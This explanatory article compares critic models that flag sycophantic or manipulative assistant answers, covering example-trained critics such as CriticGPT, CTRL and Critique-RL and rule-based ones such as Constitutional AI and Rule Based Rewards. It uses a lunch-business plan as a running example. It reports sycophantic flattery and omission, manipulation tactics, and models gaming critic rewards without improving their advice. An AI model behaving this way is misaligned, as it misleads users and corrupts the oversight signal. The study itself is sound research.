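# Critic models that flag sycophantic or manipulative AI answers: training on examples versus applying written rules

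## What a critic model does and what it is asked to catch

A critic model is an AI system that reports what is wrong with another AI system's output. The system it reviews, called the answering model, is usually a chat assistant built on a large language model. Developers use critics to find bugs in code and to screen dangerous content. More recently, they have tried to catch two faults that users often miss: sycophancy, which is roughly flattery and undue agreement, and manipulation. The two main ways to build such a critic are to train a model on many labelled examples of good and bad answers, or to give a capable model written rules to apply.

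Suppose a user has spent a year planning a lunch-delivery business and intends to quit her job next month to start it. She proudly shares the plan with an assistant and asks for its opinion. Each meal sells for $9 and uses $4 of ingredients and $1 of packaging, leaving $4. She expects to sell 1,000 meals a month and make $1,000 after paying $3,000 in rent and wages. But she forgot to include delivery in her profit table, and the appendix contains a courier's quote of $5 per meal. With delivery included, she loses $1 on every meal before paying rent or wages. The assistant replies that the menu is well chosen, the margins are strong and she plainly has the instincts of a founder.

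A good critic would write something like this:

> The margins are negative, but the answer calls them strong. The profit table omits delivery, which the appendix lists at $5 a meal. With delivery included, the business loses $4,000 a month at the planned volume. The user is about to leave her job based on these figures, so the answer should state this error first. The praise for the menu is fair and can stay.

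The comment points to the place in the plan where anyone can check it, and it doesn't criticize the part of the answer that was right. Many critics return only a number between 0 and 1 or a label such as "sycophantic". Labels are easy to count, but a person who receives only a label still has to find the courier's quote.

Most assistants are already trained with one kind of critic, called a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, and the reward model learns from their judgments to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often. The reward model gives a score without reasons. It may also contribute to sycophancy, since raters may favour flattery. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 researchers, and 88.7% agreed that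 RLHF or similar preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy.

### Four jobs for a critic

The comment on the lunch plan could go to a person whose job is to grade the assistant's answers. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that much manipulation works below awareness, so a grader may miss or even reward it. They suggest that AI-written critiques could help. A written comment suits this job better than a score because the grader can check it against the plan and overrule it.

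It could also go to the user, as a warning beside the answer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, have this use in mind, partly because they doubt that companies will remove a behaviour that keeps users coming back. Their detector reads only the response, not the user's question, because outside auditors often lack the rest of the conversation. With that restriction, a detector could miss the problem in the lunch plan. "The margins are strong" is accurate if the plan has strong margins, and nothing in its wording reveals the missing courier.

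A third use is to block the answer, or send it back for rewriting, before the user sees it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that blocks unsafe images and video in real time as other models generate them. Content moderation is a different problem from catching flattery, but in both cases the check has to finish while the user waits. The check also costs money, and in some launches OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning.

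Finally, the developer can use the critic's verdicts to train the answering model to produce fewer answers that the critic marks down. El-Sayed and colleagues propose using manipulation classifiers as reward models for this purpose. Mistakes matter more here than in warnings, because a mistaken reward affects every later answer instead of misleading one user once. The answering model can also learn to raise its score without giving better advice.

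### What counts as sycophancy

For a critic's purposes, sycophancy means fitting an answer to what the user wants to hear at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Early definitions were narrower. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces them from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do anything to make you happy in the short term, through work by Perez and colleagues on models that repeat back a user's preferred answer, to Sharma and colleagues' now popular definition of sycophancy as responses that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth.

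Since then the word has come to include praise, emotional validation and silence. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by two distinctions. A model may defer to the user's position or to the user as a person, and it may do so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Each half divides again, which gives eight cells. The table gives examples of what the assistant might do with the lunch plan in each cell. The numbers show how many of the reviewed papers cover each cell, and one paper can cover several.

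| The model defers to | Openly | By framing, omission or tone |
|---|---|---|
| a checkable claim | calls the margins strong (44) | helps with the launch schedule and never mentions the courier (11) |
| an opinion or value | agrees that quitting now is the right choice (30) | describes only founders who quit and did well (16) |
| the user's abilities | praises her founder's instincts (12) | holds the plan to a lower standard than a lender would (1) |
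| the user's feelings | calls her excitement justified, whatever the figures (11) | leaves out bad news to keep her spirits up (5) |

Research is concentrated in the top left corner, which matters for testing critics. Ye and colleagues cite two benchmarks (standard test sets) as an example. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. Both results can be correct, because the benchmarks measure different behaviors, so a critic's success on one shows little about how it would do on the other.

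In the same paper's survey, the 106 researchers rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all of them (94.3%) thought sycophancy was a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it is. The group's average ratings had a reliability of .96, where 1 is perfect, while a single expert's ratings had a reliability of .18. The experts rated one-line descriptions rather than real answers, which may have added to the disagreement, but the gap is still a reason for caution about training a critic on labels from one annotator per answer.

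Experts gave their highest rating, 2.13, to dropping a correct position after the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, and omitting feedback that could hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39. The lunch plan makes that last result look odd, because praising her instincts does the user little harm, while because of the silence about the courier she could lose her livelihood. The item's wording may partly explain the low score, since it refers to feelings but not money. A similar silence scored 1.75 when it was described as selective information in support of the user's opinion. Overall, experts recognised deference to a position whether or not it was explicit, but recognised deference to a person mainly when it was explicit. This pattern deserves moderate confidence, because it keeps its direction but loses statistical significance when the analysis treats all negative ratings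 as zero, and because 84% of the sample worked in academia.

Some researchers prefer to grade sycophancy on a scale rather than treat it as a yes-or-no category. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) grades responses on five levels by how far they validate the user's perspective, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) separates an assistant that is supportive but still offers soft criticism from one that avoids disagreement altogether. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adds severity, which covers how much truth the answer gives up and its possible real-world consequences. By that measure, an answer that misses a courier cost and one that overpraises a company name are both sycophantic but differ greatly in severity. A critic that answers only yes or no hides this difference, and whoever sets its threshold is making a choice about severity,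 intentionally or not.

A more basic objection is to the term "sycophancy" itself, which describes behaviour that wins human approval. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the measurement methods it reviewed asked how people perceive the behaviour, and it recommends a plainer name, such as "agreeableness bias", where nobody has asked. This is a fair point about naming, but it has less force against a critic meant to protect the user's interests, since the owner of the lunch plan may be delighted with her answer even if it doesn't serve her interests.

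### What counts as manipulation

El-Sayed and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, define an AI output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what a person believes, prefers or does. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion shares the first condition but works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Older philosophical accounts also require that the manipulator act intentionally. This definition does not, which helps a critic model because it can examine the text but not the intentions behind it.

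A sycophantic assistant changes its answer to suit the user. Manipulation means steering the user towards some belief or act, and it doesn't require flattery. For example, an assistant would be manipulating the hesitant founder if it told her that people who stop to consult an accountant never launch anything. The two often overlap. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy among the features by which a model builds trust and rapport. They rate this mechanism as an intermediate risk because trust makes people receptive to good and bad arguments alike. They place deception and outright manipulative strategies, such as threats, fearmongering and gaslighting (undermining someone's sense of reality), at the higher end of the risk scale.

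They also distinguish harm in the process of influence from harm in the outcome. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight, and a critic that reads only the advice has no way to determine which of them will follow it. The critic can check whether the advice relies on evidence or on shame, so judging the process is more practical.

### Four boundaries

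Politeness is the easiest related trait to distinguish from sycophancy. The experts rated a generally positive tone at −0.64, on the non-sycophantic side. Researchers can also vary agreement without changing tone. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), every version of the assistant had the same instructions on tone and style, and only its treatment of the user's views differed. The hard case is an answer that warmly praises the menu and then says that delivery "might be worth another look at some point". The answer is polite and true, but the user would finish reading it without knowing that her plan loses money, so by that test a critic should flag it.

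A critic has to distinguish sympathy for a user's feelings from agreement with the belief attached to them. Affirming a user's feelings whether or not this is appropriate scored 1.40 in the survey, whereas sympathy only where the situation warrants it scored as non-sycophantic. Ye and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which training models to be warm made them substantially more sycophantic, most of all towards users who expressed vulnerability. If the founder adds that the plan has helped her through the months since her father died, the reply should offer comfort, and perhaps the arithmetic can wait for the next message, but it has to be raised before she resigns. A critic that sees only one reply cannot tell whether the model is tactfully delaying the correction or leaving it out.

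Legitimate persuasion and manipulation often appear in the same paragraph. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same conversation, shames the client about their body. A critic that gave the whole conversation a single verdict would either wrongly flag the evidence or excuse the shaming, so it has to mark the specific passage that is manipulative. Sound arguments can also be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that giving reasons in technical language the listener cannot follow veers into manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

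From the outside, a justified change of mind looks just like caving in. *Pander Score* (2026) defines pandering as support for a factual claim that follows the user's apparent stance further than any new evidence from the user justifies. Suppose the assistant points out the courier cost, and the founder replies that her cousin will deliver for $2 a meal. Each meal then earns $2, which brings in $2,000 a month, but rent and wages are $3,000. The assistant should concede that individual meals no longer lose money. If it also calls the plan sound, it has gone further than the evidence supports and has taken the cousin's offer on trust. To catch the first error, a critic has to compare the new monthly earnings with the rent and wages.

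Jiang and colleagues designed their test to avoid the difficulty. They ask a model a neutral question many times to find its usual stance, *a*, then have the user state the opposite preference, *p*, without any argument. If *v* is the stance of the new answer, the answer counts as sycophantic exactly when *v* = *p*. This test is clear-cut because the experimenters know that the user supplied no evidence. In ordinary conversations, the critic must work out whether the user supplied any. How to judge a change of position is also unsettled, since the experts rated a change from a wrong position to a right one, after pushback, as almost exactly neutral.

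### Where the standard is kept

In a directly trained critic, these distinctions are stored in the weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. OpenAI describes the usual procedure for moderation classifiers, in which people curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under a policy. The classifier learns the boundary from what the examples have in common, without being given the policy itself. The developer must retrain the classifier to move the boundary.

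A rule-based critic receives the standard as text, along with the answer it will judge. For the lunch plan, the text might include the line "An assessment of a plan must state any error that would change the user's decision." The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, work this way. They take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning, and the developer can revise the policy without changing the model.

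The distinction between critics trained on examples and critics that apply written rules is one of degree, because a rule-based critic is itself a trained model. OpenAI built Safety Reasoner by rewarding a model for matching the judgments of human experts on policy-labelling tasks. How such a model interprets "an error that would change the user's decision" therefore depends on its training as well as on the wording. El-Sayed and colleagues describe designs that range from prompts containing only a definition of manipulation, through prompts that add a few examples, to training on 100 to 10,000 examples. They report that Jigsaw, the developer of the Perspective comment-screening tool, has trained classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A critic is mainly rule-based if editing a document would be enough to change its verdicts.

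### How to score a critic

Recall is the share of bad answers that a critic flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The two can differ widely when bad answers are rare. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked the company's assistant, Claude, for personal guidance. If 9% of 1,000 answers are sycophantic, a critic that catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would flag 72 of the 90 sycophantic answers and 91 of the 910 sound ones. Its recall would be 80%, but its precision would be 72 out of 163, or 44%, so most of its flags would be wrong. The same study found a rate of 25% in conversations about relationships. At that rate, the critic's precision would be 73%.

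AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a random bad answer a higher score than a random good one. Guessing yields 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, the share of answers that are bad, so researchers can use it to compare results between test sets. But a company cannot use it to predict how many false warnings its users will see, because that number depends on the base rate and on the score at which the critic flags an answer.

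Where to set that score depends on the critic's job. A warning shown to users needs high precision, or people will learn to ignore it. A first filter needs high recall, because later checks never see the answers it misses. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast, high-recall classifiers and sends only the content they flag to the slower Safety Reasoner.

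## Critics trained directly on examples

A directly trained critic is either a classifier or a text critic. A classifier reads an answer and returns a probability, such as 0.8 that the answer is sycophantic. A text critic writes comments, like the one on the lunch plan that pointed to the courier's quote. Researchers have trained most published text critics on code, mathematics and general writing, so we largely have to infer how well the method would work for sycophancy.

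A classifier is trained on labeled answers. People can supply the labels, or researchers can produce them automatically, for example by reversing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer reverses too. For each example, the classifier assigns the correct label a probability *p*, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the log-loss, −ln *p*. If the classifier gives a flattering answer a 90% chance of being flattering, the loss is 0.11. At 10% the loss is 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The labels don't include reasons, so any feature that separates the two groups of answers will reduce the loss, even if it is unrelated to flattery.

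Labels alone are not enough to train a text critic. Somebody also has to write sample comments, rate the model's comments, or find an automatic way to reward good ones. Rating comments is hard for much the same reason as rating answers, since a rater who doesn't know about the courier can't mark a comment down for missing it. OpenAI addressed this in 2024 by planting errors itself, so that the raters would know where the errors were.

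### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took real ChatGPT answers that consisted mostly of Python code and edited each one to introduce a subtle bug. They then wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had just found it in a review. In the paper's example, a function should return several separate empty lists, and the contractor changes it to return the same list several times, so that editing one edits them all.

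The contractors also had to try their bug on an existing critic model, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. This rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even though the team did not enforce it strictly. Dividing the paper's token totals by its average lengths gives roughly 7,300 altered answers.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered answer, three from models and one made from the contractor's own explanation. The contractor rated each critique on scales from 1 to 7 for whether it found the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, how concise it was and its overall quality. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

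Inserting bugs takes a lot of work, but the team had evidence that it was useful. Raters agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug than when they compared critiques of unaltered code. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, although that comparison used ratings from GPT-4 instead of people.

The last step happens when the critic is in use. The system forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and extends those, for four rounds. This yields 28 candidate critiques. The system then picks the one with the highest value of

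reward score + λ × number of passages quoted,

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.7. With λ at zero the short critique wins. With λ at 0.2 the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, and the long one wins. A higher λ finds more real bugs and also invents more, and the developer can change it without retraining anything.

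### What CriticGPT achieved

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of inserted bugs to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the programming library. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could beat the models, but they compared the models with the kind of reviewer OpenAI was paying.

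The project's most quoted figure, 63%, is for natural bugs that ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had caught. In the paper's abstract, it is the share of cases in which raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones, but in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), it is the share in which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both descriptions are correct, because the two results happen to be almost equal, as an appendix to the paper shows.

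| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person alone | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 |

The intervals look narrow partly because they are 69% intervals rather than the usual 95%. The last row is also the source of the announcement's claim that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. "Outperform" here means that another rater preferred their critique, not that they found more bugs.

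The teams' critiques were preferred no more often than CriticGPT's alone, but they contained fewer invented problems. The people on these teams received CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and mostly kept or deleted them, adding new ones less often. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but not more than CriticGPT's. People working alone invented the fewest problems, followed by the teams, CriticGPT and ChatGPT. On the lunch plan, the critic might find the courier's quote while the grader deletes an unfair complaint about the menu. However, OpenAI reports that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading an invented problem.

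Training CriticGPT took little compute compared with building a bigger model. The team estimated, by rough extrapolation, that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search step. But this gain was on the kind of bug CriticGPT had trained on. Without the search step, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. A sycophancy critic trained mostly on examples of added praise might likewise stop mentioning bad news that an answer had left out.

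The most encouraging result for subjects other than code came from ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique had found something that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first contains only answers that the critic had flagged, and the reviewers had read a critique of each one before judging it.

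CriticGPT's critiques made no significant difference in one test, where contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a competition programming problem without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because the solutions took far more computation to produce than the critiques did. The project also did not test whether ChatGPT improves when its raters have a critic, although that improvement was the purpose of the work.

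Some of CriticGPT's limits matter more for sycophancy than for code. It worked on short answers with errors in one identifiable place, and it attaches every comment to a quotation. It could easily quote "The margins are strong," but an answer that helps with the launch schedule and never mentions the courier contains no false sentence, so the critic would have to attach its comment to something harmless.

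McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a piece of code contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the text critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. Classifier scores did not predict a critic's performance well, which is a reason to treat classifiers and text critics as different tools, even when they are trained on the same examples.

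OpenAI has since put a trained code reviewer into daily use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that automated review is necessary because coding systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reports that the reviewer reads every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code) and that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviewer did much better with access to the whole code repository than with only the changed lines.

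### Rewarding comments that improve the answer

Human ratings are slow and expensive. A cheaper way to train a critic is to give its comment to the answering model, let that model revise its answer, and reward the critic if the revision is better. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for code in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called CTRL. A comment earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

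Useful critiques are rare at first, so CTRL begins with a supervised stage. The researchers run each program and show the critic the results while it writes a critique. They then train the critic to write the same critique without seeing the results. In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic writes several critiques of the same program, and each one's reward is measured relative to the group. If one critique out of four leads to a passing program, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.73 for the first critique and −0.58 for each of the others, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely.

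On a set of hard programming problems, the answering model solved 7.88% at its first attempt. One round of comments from the supervised critic raised this only to 8.36%, because the comments fixed 3.52% of the programs but broke 3.03% that had been correct. After reinforcement learning, one round raised the total to 11.76% and broke only 0.85%, and three rounds raised it to 15.15%. The critic's skill at judging whether a program was correct improved mostly in the supervised stage, when it had the true test results to learn from. On a scale where 100 is perfect, its score rose from 61.19 to 68.55 in that stage, and then to 69.10 after reinforcement learning.

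Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, investigated why the judging lags behind. They trained critics on school mathematics with three rewards that depended on the revision. Two of these, one for a correct revision and one for the difference between the two attempts, produced overcautious critics that protected correct answers but left too many wrong ones alone. The third gave 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. It produced aggressive critics that fixed more mistakes but also led the answering model to abandon more correct answers. Under all three, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at the other.

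The incentives explain this. The reward depends only on what the answering model does next, not on whether the critic's verdict is correct. If the first answer is already right, the critic gets full reward for vague approval. If complaints are rewarded five times as much as approval, the critic has reason to complain.

Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the critic states whether the answer is correct and receives a reward of 1 if that verdict matches the answer key, regardless of the revision. In the second, it receives a reward for a correct revision, a smaller one for a correct verdict, and a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The results below are for a model with 3 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems.

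| Critic | Final answers correct | Critic's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Supervised training only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Critique-RL, first stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

Verdict accuracy was 13.5 points higher than with CTRL, but final-answer accuracy was only 2.5 points higher. A company that wants to put warnings beside sycophantic answers needs accurate verdicts, though someone who wants better mathematics might not find the smaller gain worth the effort. The checks on the verdict also helped in the second stage. Without them, the share of correct verdicts fell to 77.7% on MATH, and from 69.9% to 61.6% on another set of problems.

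Xi and colleagues also tested their critics with a much stronger answering model, which had 72 billion parameters. This model got 79.1% of one test set right and 21.4% of a harder, unfamiliar one. A critic's accuracy, like its precision, has to be compared with these base rates. The CTRL critic's verdicts were correct 79.4% and 21.1% of the time. A critic that approved every answer would have scored almost exactly the same, so the CTRL critic was probably doing something close to that. Critique-RL's verdicts were correct 89.2% and 46.6% of the time. It clearly learned something, but a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.6% on the harder set.

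Flattery has no answer key, and *Critique-RL* includes one experiment that also lacks one. The critic had to match the scores that a reward model gave to summaries of news articles, and its average error fell from 2.77 to 0.98 on a ten-point scale. But a critic trained this way learns the reward model's standard, including any bias towards flattery. *ProCrit* (2026) applies a similar pair of rewards to detecting sarcasm in posts with images. Its critic is rewarded when its score separates right readings from wrong ones and when its feedback improves a reading. Feedback that changes nothing earns no reward, to discourage generic remarks. Like flattery, sarcasm is a matter of tone, but sarcasm detection has labels to check against.

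### Critics matched to one answering model

A critic's comment can be right and still not help if the model receiving it cannot act on it. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a martial-arts story. A larger critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, characters and ending, while a smaller critic suggested changes such as adding a rival. The larger critic's advice scored higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but the answering model followed the smaller critic's advice far better (8.75 against 3.50) because those changes were local.

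Their method scores the whole exchange. A judge model reads the task, the first answer, the critic's comment and the revision. It assesses whether the comment names a real weakness, whether the answering model followed it, whether that aspect improved and whether everything stayed faithful to the task. It then gives one score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. After the critic trains on these scores, the answering model trains to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. The critic then trains again on the changed model, for three rounds in all.

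The researchers tested this on creative writing and research reports. On a writing benchmark, the answering model started at 72.33 out of 100. Training on revisions prompted by an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters raised its score to 75.41. With a trained critic of 8 billion parameters, the score reached 75.96, or 76.72 when training alternated between the critic and the model. The differences are small, but human judges agreed with their direction, preferring the alternating version to the version with a fixed critic on 36 of 50 prompts and the reverse on 5.

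Revising an answer often improves it, whatever the comment says. The researchers found that revising without a comment added 0.97 points, and revising with a comment written for some other answer added 0.55. A comment written for the answer being revised added 2.78, so the content did matter. Training the critic for the model that would use it also helped. That critic added 3.63 points, while critics trained for two smaller models added 2.29 and 2.75.

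This close fit has a drawback for sycophancy. Rewarding a critic more when the answering model follows its advice encourages it to raise faults that the model readily fixes. If the model readily tones down praise but often fails to tell founders that their plans lose money, even when advised to, comments about praise may score higher. The judge is supposed to guard against this by checking that the weakness is real, but the judge is also a model. A second judge, from another company, picked the same best comment for 89.5% of prompts. This shows that the scores don't depend on one model's quirks, though both models could still be biased toward flattery. Kim and colleagues did not test dialogue, and they warn that the method could also make undesirable answers more persuasive.

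### Planting sycophancy in an honest answer

OpenAI's method of inserting errors could carry over to sycophancy fairly directly. A developer would begin with an honest answer to the founder:

> The menu is well chosen, but the profit table leaves out delivery. At the courier's price of $5 you would lose $1 on every meal, before rent and wages. I wouldn't resign until you have solved that.

A contractor or a model would then write a flattering variant:

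> The menu is brilliantly chosen, and margins this strong are rare! You clearly have a founder's instincts, and delivery is a detail you can settle after the launch.

Whoever wrote the variant would also explain what is wrong with it, for example that it calls a loss a strong margin and delays mentioning the cost that makes the plan unworkable. A classifier can be trained on the pair, and people rating a critic that writes its feedback as text can check whether it identifies the faults listed in the explanation.

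These two answers differ in many ways besides honesty. The second has an exclamation mark, grander adjectives and no figures. With thousands of such pairs, a classifier could reach a very low loss just by counting exclamation marks and numbers. It would then flag an honest answer with a warm tone and approve this one: "Sales of $9,000 a month against $5,000 for ingredients and packaging give a margin of 44%." That answer is calm and precise, but it is just as harmful because it still leaves out the courier.

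Training labels can also reflect who wrote an answer. *Critique-RL* reports on a rival method, SuperCorrect, that used a strong model's output as the good examples and a weak model's as the bad ones. SuperCorrect's verdicts were correct 62.2% of the time, against 87.4% for Critique-RL. Xi and colleagues think this is probably because the weak model's work was often good on such easy problems, so the labels partly reflected which model wrote an answer rather than whether it was right. A sycophancy critic would run the same risk if people wrote the honest answers and a model wrote the flattering ones.

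One remedy is to have the same author write four versions of each answer, so that tone gives no clue to the label: honest and warm, honest and cool, flattering and warm, flattering and cool. McAleese and colleagues suggest another check with their classifiers. Small models struggled to tell altered code from unaltered code, which confirmed that the inserted bugs left no trivial sign. If a small model can easily pick out the flattering variants, the developer should suspect the data before trusting the critic's results.

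Even clean data may not resemble the sycophancy that models produce by themselves. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training models to find and repair errors inserted into a fifth of the worked solutions to multiplication and sudoku problems. The researchers first studied which mistakes the models tended to make, but the models still did not learn to correct their own. These were very small models checking their own work, so a separate critic might still work, but CriticGPT's neglect of rare error types is a milder version of the same problem.

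Models can now write the faulty examples that critics train on, including difficult ones. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) trains one model to hide mathematical errors and another to diagnose them. Training them against each other produced a better diagnosing model and errors that were harder to correct than those from simpler training. In *FLAWS* (2025), models rewrote passages of 623 scientific papers so that a key claim no longer held, and recorded what they had changed. Some models with strict safeguards occasionally refused to write false science, and they might also refuse to write flattery that could cost someone their savings.

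The developer still has to confirm that each planted fault is a fault. For mathematics, *SPC* (2025) does this by having a model finish the solution many times from the original step and from the altered one. The altered step counts as wrong only if the original leads to a correct answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never does. A rough equivalent for the lunch plan would be to show each version of the answer to a fresh model and ask whether the business would make money. If models shown the honest version say no and models shown the flattering version say yes, the rewrite is harmful. This test works because profit can be calculated. If the rewrite only praised the founder's instincts, there would be nothing to calculate, and the developer would have to ask people, who in Ye and colleagues' survey often disagreed about what counts as sycophancy.

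## Critics that apply written rules

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human labels for harmful answers with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. One reason they gave was that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and no reader can work out their combined effect, even when a company publishes them. People who disagree about flattery will also disagree about a written rule against it, but they can point to the words they object to.

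### Criticising an answer by a principle

The method begins with an assistant that has been trained only to be helpful and complies with almost any request. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The system then adds an instruction to the conversation to identify ways in which the assistant's last answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The assistant replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The system then tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the hack.

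The critic and the answering model are therefore the same model with different instructions. For the lunch plan, the instruction might be, "Identify any way in which the last answer pleases the user but works against her interests." Anthropic drew one of the 16 principles at random for each round, ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts, and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

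To test whether the critiques helped, Bai and colleagues also had the model rewrite answers without criticising them first, and scored both sets of rewrites with a reward model trained on human judgments of harm. Writing a critique first helped small models but made almost no difference to large ones. The researchers read samples from a model with 52 billion parameters and found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. They kept the step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow. A poor critique does little harm in training if the rewrite is good, but it would do more harm as a warning to the founder, who would have to act on the critique itself. These were 2022 models, though, and two years later raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code to those written by paid contractors.

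In the second stage, a model reads two answers and a principle and chooses the better answer. A reward model is then trained on the probabilities it gave the two choices, alongside human labels for helpfulness. The standard is now stored in the reward model's weights, so editing the constitution doesn't change the reward model's judgments until someone produces new labels and retrains it.

Too much training against this reward model led the assistant to add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts. This matters for sycophancy because the comfort was unearned, and none of the written principles had favoured it. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and had the impression that this helped.

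### Rule Based Rewards

OpenAI objected to this approach because a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) instead split the standard into small statements that a model can check one at a time. They studied refusals rather than sycophancy, and wanted an assistant that declines dangerous requests briefly and without lecturing, responds gently to people in distress, and helps with harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

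A proposition is a small statement that is either true or false of a given answer, such as that the answer contains a short apology, criticises the user's values, or is complete and accurate. The researchers wrote 21 propositions, along with rules for which ones should hold for each kind of request. For instance, when the assistant refuses a dangerous request, the refusal must include an apology, and a judgmental remark makes the refusal unacceptable.

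A language model called the grader reads the conversation and one proposition, with a few worked examples, and answers yes or no. The system records the probability that the grader gives to "yes", written φ. It also multiplies the relevant probabilities together to estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed, and treats these estimates as further φ values. Each φ has a weight *w*, and the weighted sum is added to the score from an ordinary reward model that has learned only about helpfulness:

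total reward = reward-model score + *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + … + *w*ₙφₙ

To find the weights, a model wrote four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer that gives the dangerous information. The rules determine which answer in each pair is better, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

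max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer's score is at least 1 higher than the other's. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 weights for each kind of request. Researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, and used those labels to improve the grader's instructions.

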